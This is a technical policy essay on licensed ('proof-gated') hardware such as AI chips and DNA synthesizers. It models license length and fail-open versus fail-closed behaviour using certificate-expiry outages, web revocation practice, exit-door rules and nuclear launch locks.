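Google started sending out a fix on March 13 and announced on March 17 that the disruption was over. Owners who had factory-reset their devices had to wait longer, because those devices could not be set up again without a new version of Google's phone app. Google expected that version to reach everyone on March 20, eleven days after the certificate expired. On March 10 Google had warned owners not to reset their devices, but resetting is common advice for a faulty device, and many people had done it before they saw the warning.

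#### What this means for a licensed chip

A store of unused licenses would not protect an AI chip from this kind of failure. If the chip checked the certificate behind each license, and an administrative mistake let that certificate expire, every stored license across the fleet would stop working at once. Petrie's firmware design avoids this problem because the chip checks licenses against a plain public key in its firmware, and that key has no expiry date. But without an expiry date, a thief who copied the matching private key could keep issuing licenses until the owners installed new firmware.

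### A faulty update at the authority

On November 17, 2026, Apple disrupted its own services. The trouble started around 11:45 a.m. Eastern time, according to MacRumors' *Apple Blames Internal Update for Outage, Says It Wasn't a Cyberattack* (2026). iMore's *Apple’s outage left users unable to activate iPhones or sign in* (2026) reported that the main disruption lasted around three hours, and Apple's status page showed no outages by 6 p.m. Apple blamed an internal update and ruled out a cyberattack, but did not say which component had failed. Thousands of users reported problems, according to Greene's *What to Know About the Apple Outage* (2026), though the number affected was probably much larger, since most people do not report an outage.

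The outage affected devices differently depending on whether they needed a new approval. A new iPhone has to contact Apple before its owner can use it, and some owners, including one whose phone arrived just as the disruption began, could not get past this step. An iPhone that was already activated kept its permission to run, though it might have signed out of its owner's Apple account or been unable to download apps. An owner who erased a phone during the outage would have needed a new approval, like the people who reset their Chromecasts.

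Apple's stores were little help. Employees in New York and Chicago told NBC News that their internal software had also failed, so the stores couldn't handle purchases or appointments.

Mac software showed a similar division. Developers who distribute a program outside Apple's store normally send it to Apple first for notarization, an automated check for malicious code. By default, a Mac blocks new programs that lack this approval. In *Apple and Other Outages* (2026), the Mac developer Michael Tsai wrote that notarization stayed down for about five more hours after Apple had largely restored its other services, and that it seemed to go down every week. Programs that Apple had already notarized did not need a second approval, but a developer with an urgent security fix would have had to wait. Such an outage can therefore leave people running older, less safe software.

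How often a device needs approval therefore matters as much as how long the authority is down. Suppose 100,000 phones each need approval once, when they are new, and their owners replace them every four years at a steady rate. A three-hour outage would affect about nine phones. If the devices needed approval for every job, the outage would stop all 100,000. It would also stop a DNA synthesizer that checked each order with an online service. For devices with renewable licenses, the number affected would fall between these two, depending on how long the licenses last.

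Tsai quoted news reports of a nationwide ground stop that delayed or canceled thousands of flights the week before Apple's outage. The US Federal Aviation Administration later paused the installation of routers linked to the failure. A ground stop keeps aircraft from taking off but lets those already in the air continue to a landing, because an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop and wait. The designer of a proof-gated drone would have to make a similar distinction, since a license that ran out in midair could be more dangerous than one that ran out on the ground.

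### A wrong clock

On March 1, 2010, millions of PlayStation 3 game consoles developed the same fault. Sony explained that the internal clock in every model except the newest had treated 2010 as a leap year, so the consoles had gone from February 28 to a nonexistent February 29. Owners could not sign in to Sony's online network, some games would not start, and some rented videos would not play even though the rental period had not ended. The problem went away about 24 hours later, when the clocks moved on to March 1.

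Sony's consoles had the wrong date. Its servers had not failed, the consoles could still reach the internet, and no certificate had been allowed to expire. A fast clock can make a device treat a good license as expired, and a slow one can keep a device running after its license should have ended. A clock that has reset to a past date can also stop a device. According to Mozilla's account, Firefox rejects a certificate before its period of validity as well as after it. Sony had warned that the date on some of its consoles might return to January 1, 2000, which is earlier than the start date of any certificate issued since.

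On the forum where Google posted its updates, one user wrote that some Chromecast owners had got past the date check and set up their devices by changing the date on the phone that ran Google's app. This was harmless for a video player whose maker wanted it to work. On a proof-gated device, the same trick would revive a lapsed license, so the owner must not be able to change the clock. But then an honest owner whose clock was wrong would need help from the authority or the manufacturer to correct it.

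Petrie's licenses measured in clock cycles would avoid this trouble, but owners could stockpile them.

A worn-out clock battery affects one device, but a bug in the date software affects every device that runs it, and a wrong time from a server that the whole fleet uses can affect them all.

### Why average uptime hides the risk

Operators often describe reliability as uptime, the percentage of the time that a device works. If each device in a fleet of 100,000 has 99.9 percent uptime, each is down for 8.76 hours a year. That figure is the same whether the devices fail separately or all at once.

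| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of devices out | 100 | 100 |
| Device-hours lost per year | 876,000 | 876,000 |
| Number out at most moments | 70 to 130 | 0 |
| Largest number out at once | Very rarely above 150 | 100,000 |
| Time per year with every device out | Practically none | 8 hours 46 minutes |

If devices fail independently, the number out at any moment follows a binomial distribution. Its average is 100,000 × 0.001 = 100. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far the number usually differs from the average, is the square root of 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 10. The chance of even 200 devices being out at once is about one in a billion billion. If a single shared fault stops every device together, the average is still 100, but the standard deviation is about 3,160, because the number out is always either zero or 100,000.

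Separate faults are easy to plan for. An operator with 150 spare devices and a steady repair crew could replace nearly everything that broke. But if a certificate or server shared by the whole fleet failed, any spares that depended on it would stop too, and the crew would have 100,000 devices to deal with instead of 100.

Real fleets have both separate and shared faults, and the shared ones matter even when they cause only a small part of the downtime. Suppose separate faults cause nine-tenths of this fleet's downtime and a shared fault causes the rest. About 90 devices would be out at an ordinary moment, close to the number if every fault were separate. But the whole fleet would also be out for an average of 53 minutes a year.

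Those minutes need not come every year. A fleet whose only weakness was a shared fault could run perfectly for almost ten years, stop completely for just over three and a half days, and still have 99.9 percent uptime for the decade. Anyone who inspected its record in the ninth year would see no failures. The Chromecast certificate followed a similar pattern. If it caused no other trouble in its ten years, the devices had about 99.8 percent uptime over that period, even with the eight-day outage from March 9 to March 17, 2025. O2 went almost 23 hours without full service in 2018, which by itself would have reduced its uptime for the year only to about 99.7 percent.

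Past performance is also a poor guide because owners may not know what their devices share. O2 did not know about the certificate in Ericsson's software. In November 2026, customers of several large American banks had trouble reaching their accounts because of a technical fault at JPMorgan Chase, according to an Associated Press report that Tsai quoted. Most of them had probably never considered that their bank's website might depend on another bank. It can also be hard to work out afterward which failures had a common cause. The security expert Bruce Schneier judged that month's outages to be unrelated, and Tsai replied that he was not sure how Schneier could know.

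A better measure would include the largest share of the fleet that any single fault could stop. To find that share, the authority would have to list every certificate, server, software version and time source its devices rely on, and count how many devices rely on each. After its outage, Mozilla similarly decided that it needed an inventory of everything in Firefox that could expire and cause trouble. Such a list would be more useful to a hospital or a data center than an uptime figure with one more decimal place.

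An authority could limit how many devices one missed renewal stops by dividing the fleet among several certificates. Suppose it used ten intermediate certificates with different expiry dates, each covering 10,000 of the 100,000 devices. One missed renewal would stop a tenth of the fleet, and the remaining devices could take over some of the work. The expected number of devices stopped would stay the same, because there would be ten renewals to miss instead of one. If each renewal had a 1 percent chance of being missed, that number would be 1,000 with one certificate or ten.

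The benefit also depends on whether the ten renewals are separate in practice. If one employee kept all ten dates in one calendar and then left the company, the authority could miss several in a row. The devices might also run the same software, as the networks in Britain and Japan did. Ericsson's fault affected only two versions, so an operator running a different version would have escaped it. But if the authority keeps several versions in use, it has to test and maintain each of them, and an attacker has more versions in which to look for a flaw.

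## How long a permission should last

An authority can protect a fleet from short outages by issuing longer licenses. A device with three days left on its license keeps running if the authority's servers fail for an afternoon. But a stolen device also keeps running for up to three days after the authority decides to stop it. The deliberately simple model below roughly quantifies this tradeoff. It does not come from the literature on chip licensing, and its inputs are illustrative.

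### Reserve and delay

If each license lasts L hours and the device replaces it with a new one every r hours, the device has L hours left just after a renewal and L − r just before the next. With L = 24 and r = 6, it always has between 18 and 24 hours left. If it loses contact at a random moment, the time left is equally likely to be anywhere in that range and averages L − r/2, or 21 hours.

The device therefore survives any outage shorter than L − r, if it renews as soon as contact returns. If the authority refuses to renew the license, the device keeps running for L − r/2 hours on average. Each hour added to the license adds an hour to both figures.

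To estimate downtime, the model also needs a pattern of outages. Suppose there are λ outages a year and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of μ hours. Under this distribution, the chance that an outage lasts longer than u hours is e^(−u/μ), and an outage that has already lasted u hours will last another μ hours on average. A device with u hours left when contact is lost will therefore be down for an average of μe^(−u/μ) hours per outage. Averaging this over all values of u from L − r to L, and multiplying by the number of outages, gives the expected downtime per device in hours a year:

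λ × (μ²/r) × e^(−L/μ) × (e^(r/μ) − 1)

The important term is e^(−L/μ). Lengthening the license by the length of an average outage cuts downtime by a factor of about 2.7. The terms containing r account for the part of the license the device has already used when the outage begins.

With two outages a year lasting six hours on average, a device with no reserve would be down for 12 hours a year. If the device renews its license every six hours, a six-hour license reduces this to 7.6 hours, a 24-hour license to 0.38 hours, and a 72-hour license to about half a second.

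Renewing more often also reduces downtime. A device with a 24-hour license has an expected downtime of 2.9 hours a year if it renews once a day, 0.38 if it renews every six hours, and 0.24 if it renews every hour. Renewing every hour instead of every six hours gains little and takes six times as many requests to the authority. A week-long license that the owner replaces only when it runs out causes 0.43 hours of downtime a year from these outages, slightly more than the 24-hour license renewed every six hours, because some outages begin when the license has almost run out. It also lets a refused device run for an average of 84 hours instead of 21.

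### Rare long outages

One ten-day outage per decade would add an average of about 17 hours of downtime a year for a device with a 72-hour license. The license has 69 hours left on average when the outage starts, so the device is down for the remaining 171 hours.

| License length, renewed every 6 hours | Average running time after a refusal | Yearly downtime from ordinary outages | Yearly downtime from the ten-day outage | Total |
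|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 7.6 hours | 23.7 hours | 31.3 hours |
| 24 hours | 21 hours | 0.38 hours | 21.9 hours | 22.3 hours |
| 72 hours | 69 hours | Half a second | 17.1 hours | 17.1 hours |
| 168 hours (7 days) | 165 hours | Practically none | 7.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 246 hours (10¼ days) | 243 hours | Practically none | None | Practically none |

Once a license lasts longer than about a day, rare long outages cause nearly all the remaining downtime, and only a much longer license prevents it. An exponential distribution would hide this risk, because with a mean of six hours, the chance that any given outage lasts ten days or more is about four in a billion billion.

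In practice, very long outages are often far more common than an exponential distribution would predict. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern, called a heavy tail, in records of unplanned equipment failures from grid operators in Europe and North America. Staff can fix most such failures within hours, but a major fault may need special equipment or specialists who are not on site, and then the repair takes more than a day. The paper cites an earlier analysis of 14 years of repairs on one American network, which fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.84. Under the paper's formula, that exponent means that about one in seven repairs that take longer than a day will take longer than ten days.

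A few major events can account for most of the time that customers spend without power. American electricity customers were without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, and hurricanes and other major events caused 80 percent of that, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). Ordinary interruptions add up to about two hours a year and change little, while major events averaged nearly four hours a year over the previous decade and nearly nine in 2024. Someone who chose a license length after watching the grid for a few quiet years would probably make it too short.

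Lost internet connections are closer to what a licensed device would face. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen) is a review by the internet company Cloudflare of the main disruptions in the second quarter of 2026. Sudan's government shut down the internet ten times during school exams, for about 3.5 hours each time, and Iraq's did so three times for about 90 minutes each. A cut cable took one of Saint Lucia's largest providers offline for about 20 hours. Iran began to reconnect after 88 days, about 35 times as long as the other outages combined.

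A device with a 24-hour license, renewed every six hours, would have kept working through all the Sudanese and Iraqi shutdowns. In Saint Lucia it might have stopped for up to two hours. In Iran, a device with either a 24-hour or a week-long license would have been off for nearly three months, unless someone had brought in licenses by another route. A license long enough to last through the Iranian shutdown would be too long to be useful against a thief.

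No comparable public record exists for license servers, since almost nobody runs them for equipment of this kind. Their ordinary outages may well be shorter than a power company's. But Google needed eight days to restore the Chromecasts after their certificate expired, so a ten-day outage once a decade is a plausible assumption.

### Adding the cost of misuse

If downtime were the only concern, the best license would never expire. Finding the best length requires three more quantities. C_stop is the cost of each hour that a device is off when it should be running, and C_run is the cost of each hour that a device runs when it should be off. ν is the number of justified refusals per device per year, so ν = 0.001 means the authority has good reason to stop one device in a thousand each year.

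The yearly cost per device is then C_stop times the expected downtime, plus C_run × ν × (L − r/2). Adding an hour to the license increases the second part by C_run × ν. It reduces the first part by C_stop times the number of outages per year that outlast the license, because each of those would now stop the device an hour later. The authority should keep lengthening the license until the two amounts are equal. This rule works for any pattern of outages. For exponential ones it gives

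L* = μ × ln[ C_stop × λμ × (e^(r/μ) − 1) / (C_run × ν × r) ]

where L* is the best length and ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction represents the harm that outages do, and grows when they are more frequent or when stopping a device is more expensive. The bottom represents the harm from misuse. Because of the logarithm, even a large change in either has a moderate effect on L*, while the μ in front means that longer outages call for longer licenses. If the formula gives less than r, the authority should use the shortest practical length, since a license shorter than r would run out before each renewal.

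Suppose an hour of lost use costs $10, one device in a thousand should be refused permission each year, and the outages are the same as before.

| Cost of an hour of misuse | Best length with ordinary outages only | Best length with a ten-day outage each decade |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 49 hours | 246 hours |
| $100 | 35 hours | 245 hours |
| $1,000 | 21 hours | 240 hours, though two days costs almost the same |
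| $10,000 | 7.4 hours | 8 hours |
| $100,000 | 6 hours | 6 hours |

With only ordinary outages, each tenfold increase in the cost of misuse shortens the best license by about 14 hours. In the last row the formula gives a negative number, so the license should be as short as the renewal interval allows, and it may be worth renewing more often to shorten it further.

The ten-day outage makes the choice much more abrupt. An extra hour of license saves an hour of that outage once a decade, which is worth $1 a year. If misuse costs $100 an hour, the extra hour costs only 10 cents a year, so the authority should make the license long enough to cover the whole outage. If misuse costs $10,000 an hour, the extra hour costs $10 a year, and the authority should accept that a ten-day outage will stop the fleet. Real outages vary in length, so in practice the best license length would change more gradually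 with the cost of misuse. Still, a designer who expects long outages has to decide whether to cover them, because extending the license from one day to three will barely help.

C_run is the least certain input. A stolen chip used to render films does little harm beyond the theft, while a DNA synthesizer used to make a virus could do enormous harm. For the synthesizer, almost any estimate of the harm would favor the shortest practical license, unless justified refusals were extremely rare.

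### What the model leaves out

In Petrie's embedded design, a chip loses its whole allowance when it powers off, so if it restarts while the authority is unreachable, it stays off until contact returns. If a chip restarts once every 30 days on average, at times unrelated to the outages, this adds about six minutes of downtime a year with the ordinary outages above. That is not much, but it is hundreds of times the downtime that the model predicts for a 72-hour license, and a longer license would not reduce it. The loss would be greater if restarts tended to coincide with outages.

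**Stored licenses.** For a device with unused licenses in its memory, L should be the total time it can run without hearing from the authority. Petrie's firmware licenses are measured in clock cycles, so this time depends on the chip's speed. A chip running at half the speed takes twice as long to use them up.

The model assumes that every device restarts as soon as the authority returns, but recovery may be slower. With a six-hour license, about 1.3 ordinary outages a year outlast the device's reserve. With a 24-hour license, this happens about once in 16 years. If each stop took ten extra hours to clear up, the six-hour license would add nearly 13 hours of downtime a year and the 24-hour license about 38 minutes. Failed requests may slow recovery by creating more traffic. When the registry for German web addresses began issuing invalid signatures in May 2026, Ohlsen found that queries for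 those addresses rose worldwide, as computers that would normally have reused a stored answer kept sending new queries.

The formula treats the number and length of outages as fixed, but an attacker can choose both. To stop every device in a fleet, the attacker has to keep the authority unreachable for L hours. Doing this for six hours is much easier than for ten days, because a longer block gives the authority's staff more time to look for the cause and arrange other ways to deliver licenses. Shortening the license could therefore attract more attacks, so where attacks are likely, the best length is longer than the formula suggests.

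When the harm comes from completing a job, refusing to renew a device's license helps only if the license ends before the job does. If a synthesizer needs eight hours to make a dangerous sequence, a 72-hour license renewed every six hours always leaves it enough time after a refusal, but a six-hour license does not. A large AI training run can take months, so refusing to renew even a week-long license could prevent most of it. The authority also can't refuse renewal until it discovers the misuse. If it takes three weeks to learn of a theft, cutting the license from three days to six hours reduces the thief's total running time by only about an eighth.

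If the authority is down long enough, all its devices stop within r hours of one another. The loss from stopping 100,000 devices together may be much more than 100,000 times the loss from stopping one, because no other devices are left to take over the work. C_stop should include that extra loss, which again favors a longer license.

### Licenses and certificates in use

Computer scientists have faced a version of this problem since at least the 1980s. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a system in which computers keep temporary copies of files from a central server. The server gives each computer a lease, which guarantees that for a set time nobody will change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes, the server must wait for the lease to end before letting anyone else change the file. Shorter leases reduce this wait but make computers request extensions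 more often.

Using measurements from a working system, they found that a lease of about ten seconds was enough. It cut the traffic needed to keep the copies consistent to a tenth of what it would have been without leases, and the server's total load was only 4.5 percent higher than it would have been with leases that never ended. Their lease is much shorter than any proposed chip license partly because they assumed that failures were too rare to affect average performance. They were mainly balancing renewal traffic against unnecessary waiting, whereas a license model has to treat outages as a central concern.

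Web certificates are a closer comparison. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right site, and a thief who steals the site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. Revoking the certificate is supposed to prevent this but often fails, so Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free web certificates, shortened their lifetimes. *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, from ISRG, the organization behind Let's Encrypt, describes the first six-day certificate, which Let's Encrypt issued to itself on February 19, 2025. These certificates were to carry no address where a browser could check for revocation, so they rely on expiry alone.

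Six-day certificates became available to everyone in January 2026, according to *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026). Each lasts 160 hours, and ISRG recommends renewing every two to three days. In the model's terms, a site that renews every three days can survive any outage shorter than 88 hours, and a certificate that the authority declines to renew stays valid for another 124 hours on average. With a 90-day certificate renewed after 60 days, a site can survive any outage shorter than 30 days, but a certificate that the authority declines to renew stays valid for another 60 days on average.

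Ristić (2026), a security writer who tried the new certificates, expected sites to renew them after about four days. *Let’s Encrypt’s Six-Day Certificates Generally Available* calculated that a server checking once a day would have about three chances to renew before expiry, compared with about thirty for a 90-day certificate, and concluded that organizations would need staff on weekend shifts. Renewal after four days leaves 64 hours, so if renewals start failing at 6 p.m. on Friday, the certificate can expire at 10 a.m. on Monday.

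Let's Encrypt has kept the six-day certificates optional, except for those that cover a numerical internet address instead of a name, because such addresses change hands more often. McPherrin wrote that Let's Encrypt had no plan to make six-day certificates the default, because not everyone had automated renewal or was comfortable with such a short lifetime. The default lifetime will fall from 90 days to 64 on February 10, 2027, according to Markovic (2026), *Let’s Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days*. It will then fall to 45 days by 2028 under industry rules described in Let’s Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025).

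Markovic warns administrators with fixed renewal schedules to update them. A server that renews every 60 days has 30 days to spare with today's 90-day certificate, but will have only four with a 64-day certificate. With a 45-day certificate, it would have no valid certificate for 15 days in every 60. An authority that shortened its licenses without making devices renew them more often could disable its own fleet in the same way.

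Websites can probably accept shorter permissions than proof-gated devices could. If Let's Encrypt is down for a week, a site can get a certificate from another authority, such as Google's, but a chip that accepts licenses from only one authority couldn't switch. Google's authority lets customers choose a certificate's length in days, with a minimum of one, according to Ristić.

Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, which is reasonable if there is another way to deliver them when the network is down. Suppose a broken network connection takes ten days to repair, but a courier can bring new licenses within two. A 72-hour license renewed every six hours has at least 66 hours left when the connection fails, so the courier arrives before it expires and the chips keep running. This removes much of the danger from long network outages, but a courier cannot help if the authority is unable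 to sign new licenses. In that case, the existing license has to last until the authority recovers.

Licenses need not be the same length for every device. Gray and Cheriton suggested setting the length of each lease according to the file and the computer, and an authority could do the same with licenses. Suppose an hour of lost use costs $10 and an hour of misuse costs $100. If justified refusals affect one device in a thousand each year at well-known data centers, the model gives a license length of about ten days there. If they affect one in ten among chips sold through dealers with a history of smuggling, it gives about eight hours. The difference would be defensible on these numbers, but varying the lengths would also let the authority quietly pressure an owner by shortening its licenses without refusing any.

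## What a device should do when the authority is silent

However long a license lasts, some outages will outlast it. The device then has to either run without permission or stop. A simple rule compares the expected cost of the two choices over the next hour. Let q be the chance that a device that has lost contact is one the authority would have refused. Let H be the harm from running such a device for an hour, and C the cost of stopping a legitimate device for an hour. (These are C_run and C_stop from the license model.) If the device runs, the expected cost is qH. If it stops, the expected cost is (1 − q)C. Failing closed is therefore better when

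q > C/(C + H)

If an hour of misuse and an hour of needless stoppage do equal harm, the device should stop only when the probability that it is being misused exceeds 50 percent. If misuse does 999 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent.

Misused devices can be much more common among silent devices than in the fleet as a whole. For example, a fleet might have 100,000 devices, 100 of which the authority would refuse for misuse. If each legitimate device is out of contact for one hour in a thousand, about 100 legitimate devices are silent at an ordinary moment. If the misusers have disconnected all 100 of their devices, then q, the misused share of silent devices, is 50 percent. But if the authority's servers go down, all 100,000 devices lose contact, and q is only 0.1 percent.

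A device could respond much better if it could distinguish a general outage from a cut cable. It could request signed statements from other devices about whether they had received messages from the authority. That would help honest owners, but a smuggler with 500 chips in a shielded room could have them all truthfully report receiving nothing. The device would therefore need statements from devices with other owners, but it cannot get them if someone has cut it off.

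The longer a device has been silent, the more likely it is to be misused, because legitimately used devices reconnect when their outages end. Suppose that one in 10,000 devices that have just lost contact is misused and will never reconnect, and that outages of legitimately used devices last six hours on average and follow the same exponential pattern as before. The odds of misuse then grow by a factor of about 2.7 every six hours, and q reaches 0.1 percent after about 14 hours. The rule therefore leads to a grace period, which the time left on a license can provide. If some legitimately used devices lose contact for weeks, q rises more slowly and the grace period should be longer.

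### When someone can cause the silence

A device that fails open keeps running when it receives no answer from the authority. Someone misusing a device in their possession can usually unplug a cable to block the authority's refusal, and will do so if that keeps the device running. Remote disablement then stops only people who forget to disconnect the device or have no way to.

If devices fail closed, an enemy of their users can stop a rival's data center or another country's drones by blocking contact with the authority until the licenses run out.

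A designer considering whether to switch a fleet from failing closed to failing open has to use the q that would apply after the change, which past records can understate. While the fleet fails closed, a misuser gains nothing by disconnecting, so nearly all the silent devices belong to honest owners and the recorded q is tiny. Once the devices failed open, misusers would start disconnecting. In the fleet of 100,000, failing open would let 100 misused devices run at any moment, while failing closed would stop about 100 legitimate ones, so failing closed would be better whenever H is greater than C.

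When both kinds of adversary are plausible, neither failing open nor failing closed is safe. It may then be more useful to make silence harder to cause, for example by delivering licenses by satellite and courier as well as over the internet.

### Browsers and failed revocation checks

Browser makers have had to deal with both adversaries. Browsers can check a certificate's status online through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), and most accepted the certificate if no answer came. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome, called this soft-fail and explained the reasons for it in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Some queries fail because of ordinary network trouble. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks the status service until the guest logs in, but the login page itself needs a certificate, so a browser that required an answer couldn't load it. And if every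 browser required an answer, attackers could make many websites unreachable by overwhelming one issuer's status service.

But soft-fail did not stop the attackers it was meant for. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker must first intercept the victim's traffic, perhaps with a fake Wi-Fi access point or through control of a country's cables, and can then block the status query too. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared such a check to a seat belt that works 99 percent of the time but snaps in a crash. Checking also slowed connections for every user, with a successful check taking about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and it told the issuer which site the user was visiting.

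Langley did find a use for checks that fail open, which are useless only against an attacker who can keep the authority from answering. Someone who emails a malicious program signed with a stolen key usually can't interfere with the recipient's internet connection, so the recipient's computer can still ask whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

Chrome dropped most live checks and began sending its users a list of important revocations through its update system. An attacker can block these updates too, but has to do so continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of just during the attack. However, the list held only about 35,000 of 4 million revocations, or roughly 1 percent, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Firefox now stores a compressed list of all revocations recorded in public certificate logs and updates it every 12 hours, which takes about 300 kilobytes a day.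 Once this worked, Mozilla planned to switch off OCSP for the most common type of certificate. Mozilla's policy page, *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, still gives failing closed as the goal wherever possible. Because a complete list is already on the computer, the browser seldom has to choose whether to accept a certificate when the authority doesn't respond.

Let's Encrypt offered site owners a way to fail closed. A certificate could carry an instruction, called Must Staple, telling browsers to refuse the site unless its server supplied a recent statement, signed by the issuer, that the certificate had not been revoked. The server would fetch this statement in advance, so a brief outage at the issuer would not block the site. But after many years few browsers supported the option, and popular web server software handled the statements in ways that risked taking sites offline, according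 to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*. Let's Encrypt withdrew the option, and in August 2025 it closed its certificate status service.

The web has moved toward expiry instead. In 2025 a certificate could last up to 398 days, but from March 15, 2029, industry rules will limit it to 47 days, as Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* notes. Browsers reject expired certificates, so they fail closed after weeks without renewal, although they never managed to fail closed after a few seconds without an answer. This is decent evidence that people will tolerate a strict rule on a proof-gated device if it leaves them enough time to fix an ordinary fault.

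### Doors that must open

Regulators have mostly decided that exit doors should fail open. The US workplace safety standards in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) require that employees be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times, without keys, tools or special knowledge. They also prohibit any device on the door that could restrict its emergency use if the device failed. In the terms of the rule, C is the damage done by trapping someone in a fire, and H is often no more than the loss from shoplifting. Regulators accept that a thief may be able to open a lock by cutting its power.

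Building and workplace rules apply the same principle even where an open door is dangerous. *Doors in the means of egress* (Woestman, 2020) describes the electric locks that the International Building Code allows in places such as dementia units and newborn nurseries, where staff control who leaves. The building must have sprinklers or a fire detection system, and the doors must unlock when either system activates or the lock loses power. The workplace rules allow locked exits in prisons and mental facilities, but only if the employer has an evacuation plan and supervisors are always on duty, so that staff can get people out if the doors stay locked.

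Designers of proof-gated devices can often make some functions fail open and others fail closed, just as a door can fail open for people leaving and closed for people entering. A chip that has lost contact with the authority might continue work it has already started but refuse new programs.

Doors also show how to build a local override. If a motion sensor normally unlocks an exit, the exit must also have a manual button. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety requires the button to be within five feet of the door, under a sign reading "PUSH TO EXIT". The button must keep the door unlocked for at least 30 seconds, and it must cut the power to the lock directly, independent of all other electronics, so it works even if the sensor and its controller have both failed. A proof-gated device can't easily copy this, because a thief could also use a button that bypasses the secure processor.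 But an override that needs the processor's approval will fail whenever the processor does.

### Always and never

Designers of nuclear weapons cannot accept one of the two errors to avoid the other. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes their requirement as the always/never rule, under which a weapon must always work when the president authorizes it and never detonate otherwise. The "never" part has numerical limits. In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals must be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In a credible accident, the limit before the enabling signals arrive is one in a million.

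The weapon's safety design includes a component that fails closed. A strong barrier keeps electrical energy away from the firing system, but an intense fire could eventually destroy the barrier. Designers therefore place beside it a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that breaks at a lower temperature, so the fire disables the weapon before it can breach the barrier. This works because designers know how the parts respond to heat. A device that has lost contact with its authority can't rely on a comparable physical law to determine the cause.

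A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a crew from arming or launching a weapon until someone enters the right code. US land-based missile crews and missile submarine crews both need a code from outside before they can launch, so their weapons fail closed if the authority is silent. Holland (1988), a retired US rear admiral, wrote that a weapon that requires a positive command for every use becomes ineffective if communications fail. An enemy could therefore try to disarm the force by killing the people who can send the command or destroying their radios.

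Britain made the opposite choice for its missile submarines. They have no permissive action links, and each one sails with everything it needs to launch, according to Gower's *United Kingdom* (2019). Britain is small enough that a surprise attack could kill the prime minister and the designated deputies and destroy the communications system. Each new prime minister therefore writes a secret letter to every submarine commander, with instructions for that case. The commander may open it only after a long process to establish that such an attack has probably happened. The submarine also avoids transmitting, because a signal could reveal its position, so it couldn't use a license it had to request.

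A US lock prevents a crew from launching without orders, even if the crew has cut off contact. The British arrangement is designed for an enemy who destroys the authority, so it relies on procedures and the crew's discipline to prevent an unauthorized launch. Britain's authority still decides in advance how its silence should be treated, and it requires strong evidence that the silence is real. A civilian authority could similarly publish the conditions under which devices may keep running without it.

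#### The row of zeros

Operators may also disarm a lock if they fear it will stop them when they most need to act. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004), a former launch officer for America's Minuteman missiles, recalled telling Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, that the missile locks McNamara considered essential had been useless. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the code to eight zeros, and crews used their launch checklist to make sure nobody had accidentally dialed any other number. Blair wrote that the command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about the locks interfering with a wartime order. It did not activate them until 1977.

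The Air Force disputes this. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Pentagon, when asked by a congressional committee, denied that a code of eight zeros had ever been used to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A manual in effect from June 1973 gave 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches, and its launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. A March 1978 checklist added that step. The command's declassified official history for 1977 describes removing the enabling code from the launch centers so that crews would have to receive one from outside.

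These documents strongly support Blair's main point that, before 1977, a crew did not need a code from a higher authority to unlock its missiles. The Air Force's denial might still be correct under a narrow definition of "code". The documents don't establish why the command had left the locks open, and the public evidence for its motive is mostly Blair's word. The reason for the change in 1977 is better documented. The command wanted to let one member of a two-person crew sleep on duty. This weakened the rule that two people must watch each other, so the command needed a technical safeguard.

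Tegmark and Omohundro repeat the story as fact, as an example of poor security in critical infrastructure that better-proved software would improve. But a stronger lock would not have helped if its operators had still chosen the combination. A tamper-resistant device would make such workarounds harder, but its owner could still hoard licenses or keep an uncertified machine in reserve. A designer who wants a device to fail closed therefore has to persuade its operators that it will work in an emergency.

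### Between running and stopping

A device that has lost contact with the authority can run in a reduced mode, keeping a limited set of functions instead of operating fully or shutting down. Sweden's offline card payments for food, medicine and fuel are an example, and flexHEG designs could fall back on a baseline set of rules.

The decision rule can show when a reduced mode is worth having. Suppose the mode preserves 80 percent of the device's value to a legitimate owner but allows only 5 percent of the harm. If H is 999 times C, the reduced mode beats both running normally and stopping whenever q is between about 0.02 and 1.6 percent. Designers usually have to guess q, and this range is wide enough that they can be wrong by a large factor and still make the right choice.

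A reduced mode that cuts value and harm in the same proportion is never better than both full operation and shutdown. Running a chip at half speed may be close to this, since honest users and misusers would each lose half their computing. Good reduced modes block what a misuser needs and an honest user can do without for a while. For instance, an AI chip might keep running programs it has already checked but refuse to exchange data with thousands of other chips, which a large training run needs to do.

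The device could also finish its current task and then stop. This suits tasks that are short and dangerous to interrupt, such as a flight or a medical scan. The task needs a time limit, because otherwise someone misusing the device could start a task that never ends. The simplest way to set one is to have the device get permission for the whole task before starting, with a maximum duration that leaves some time to spare.

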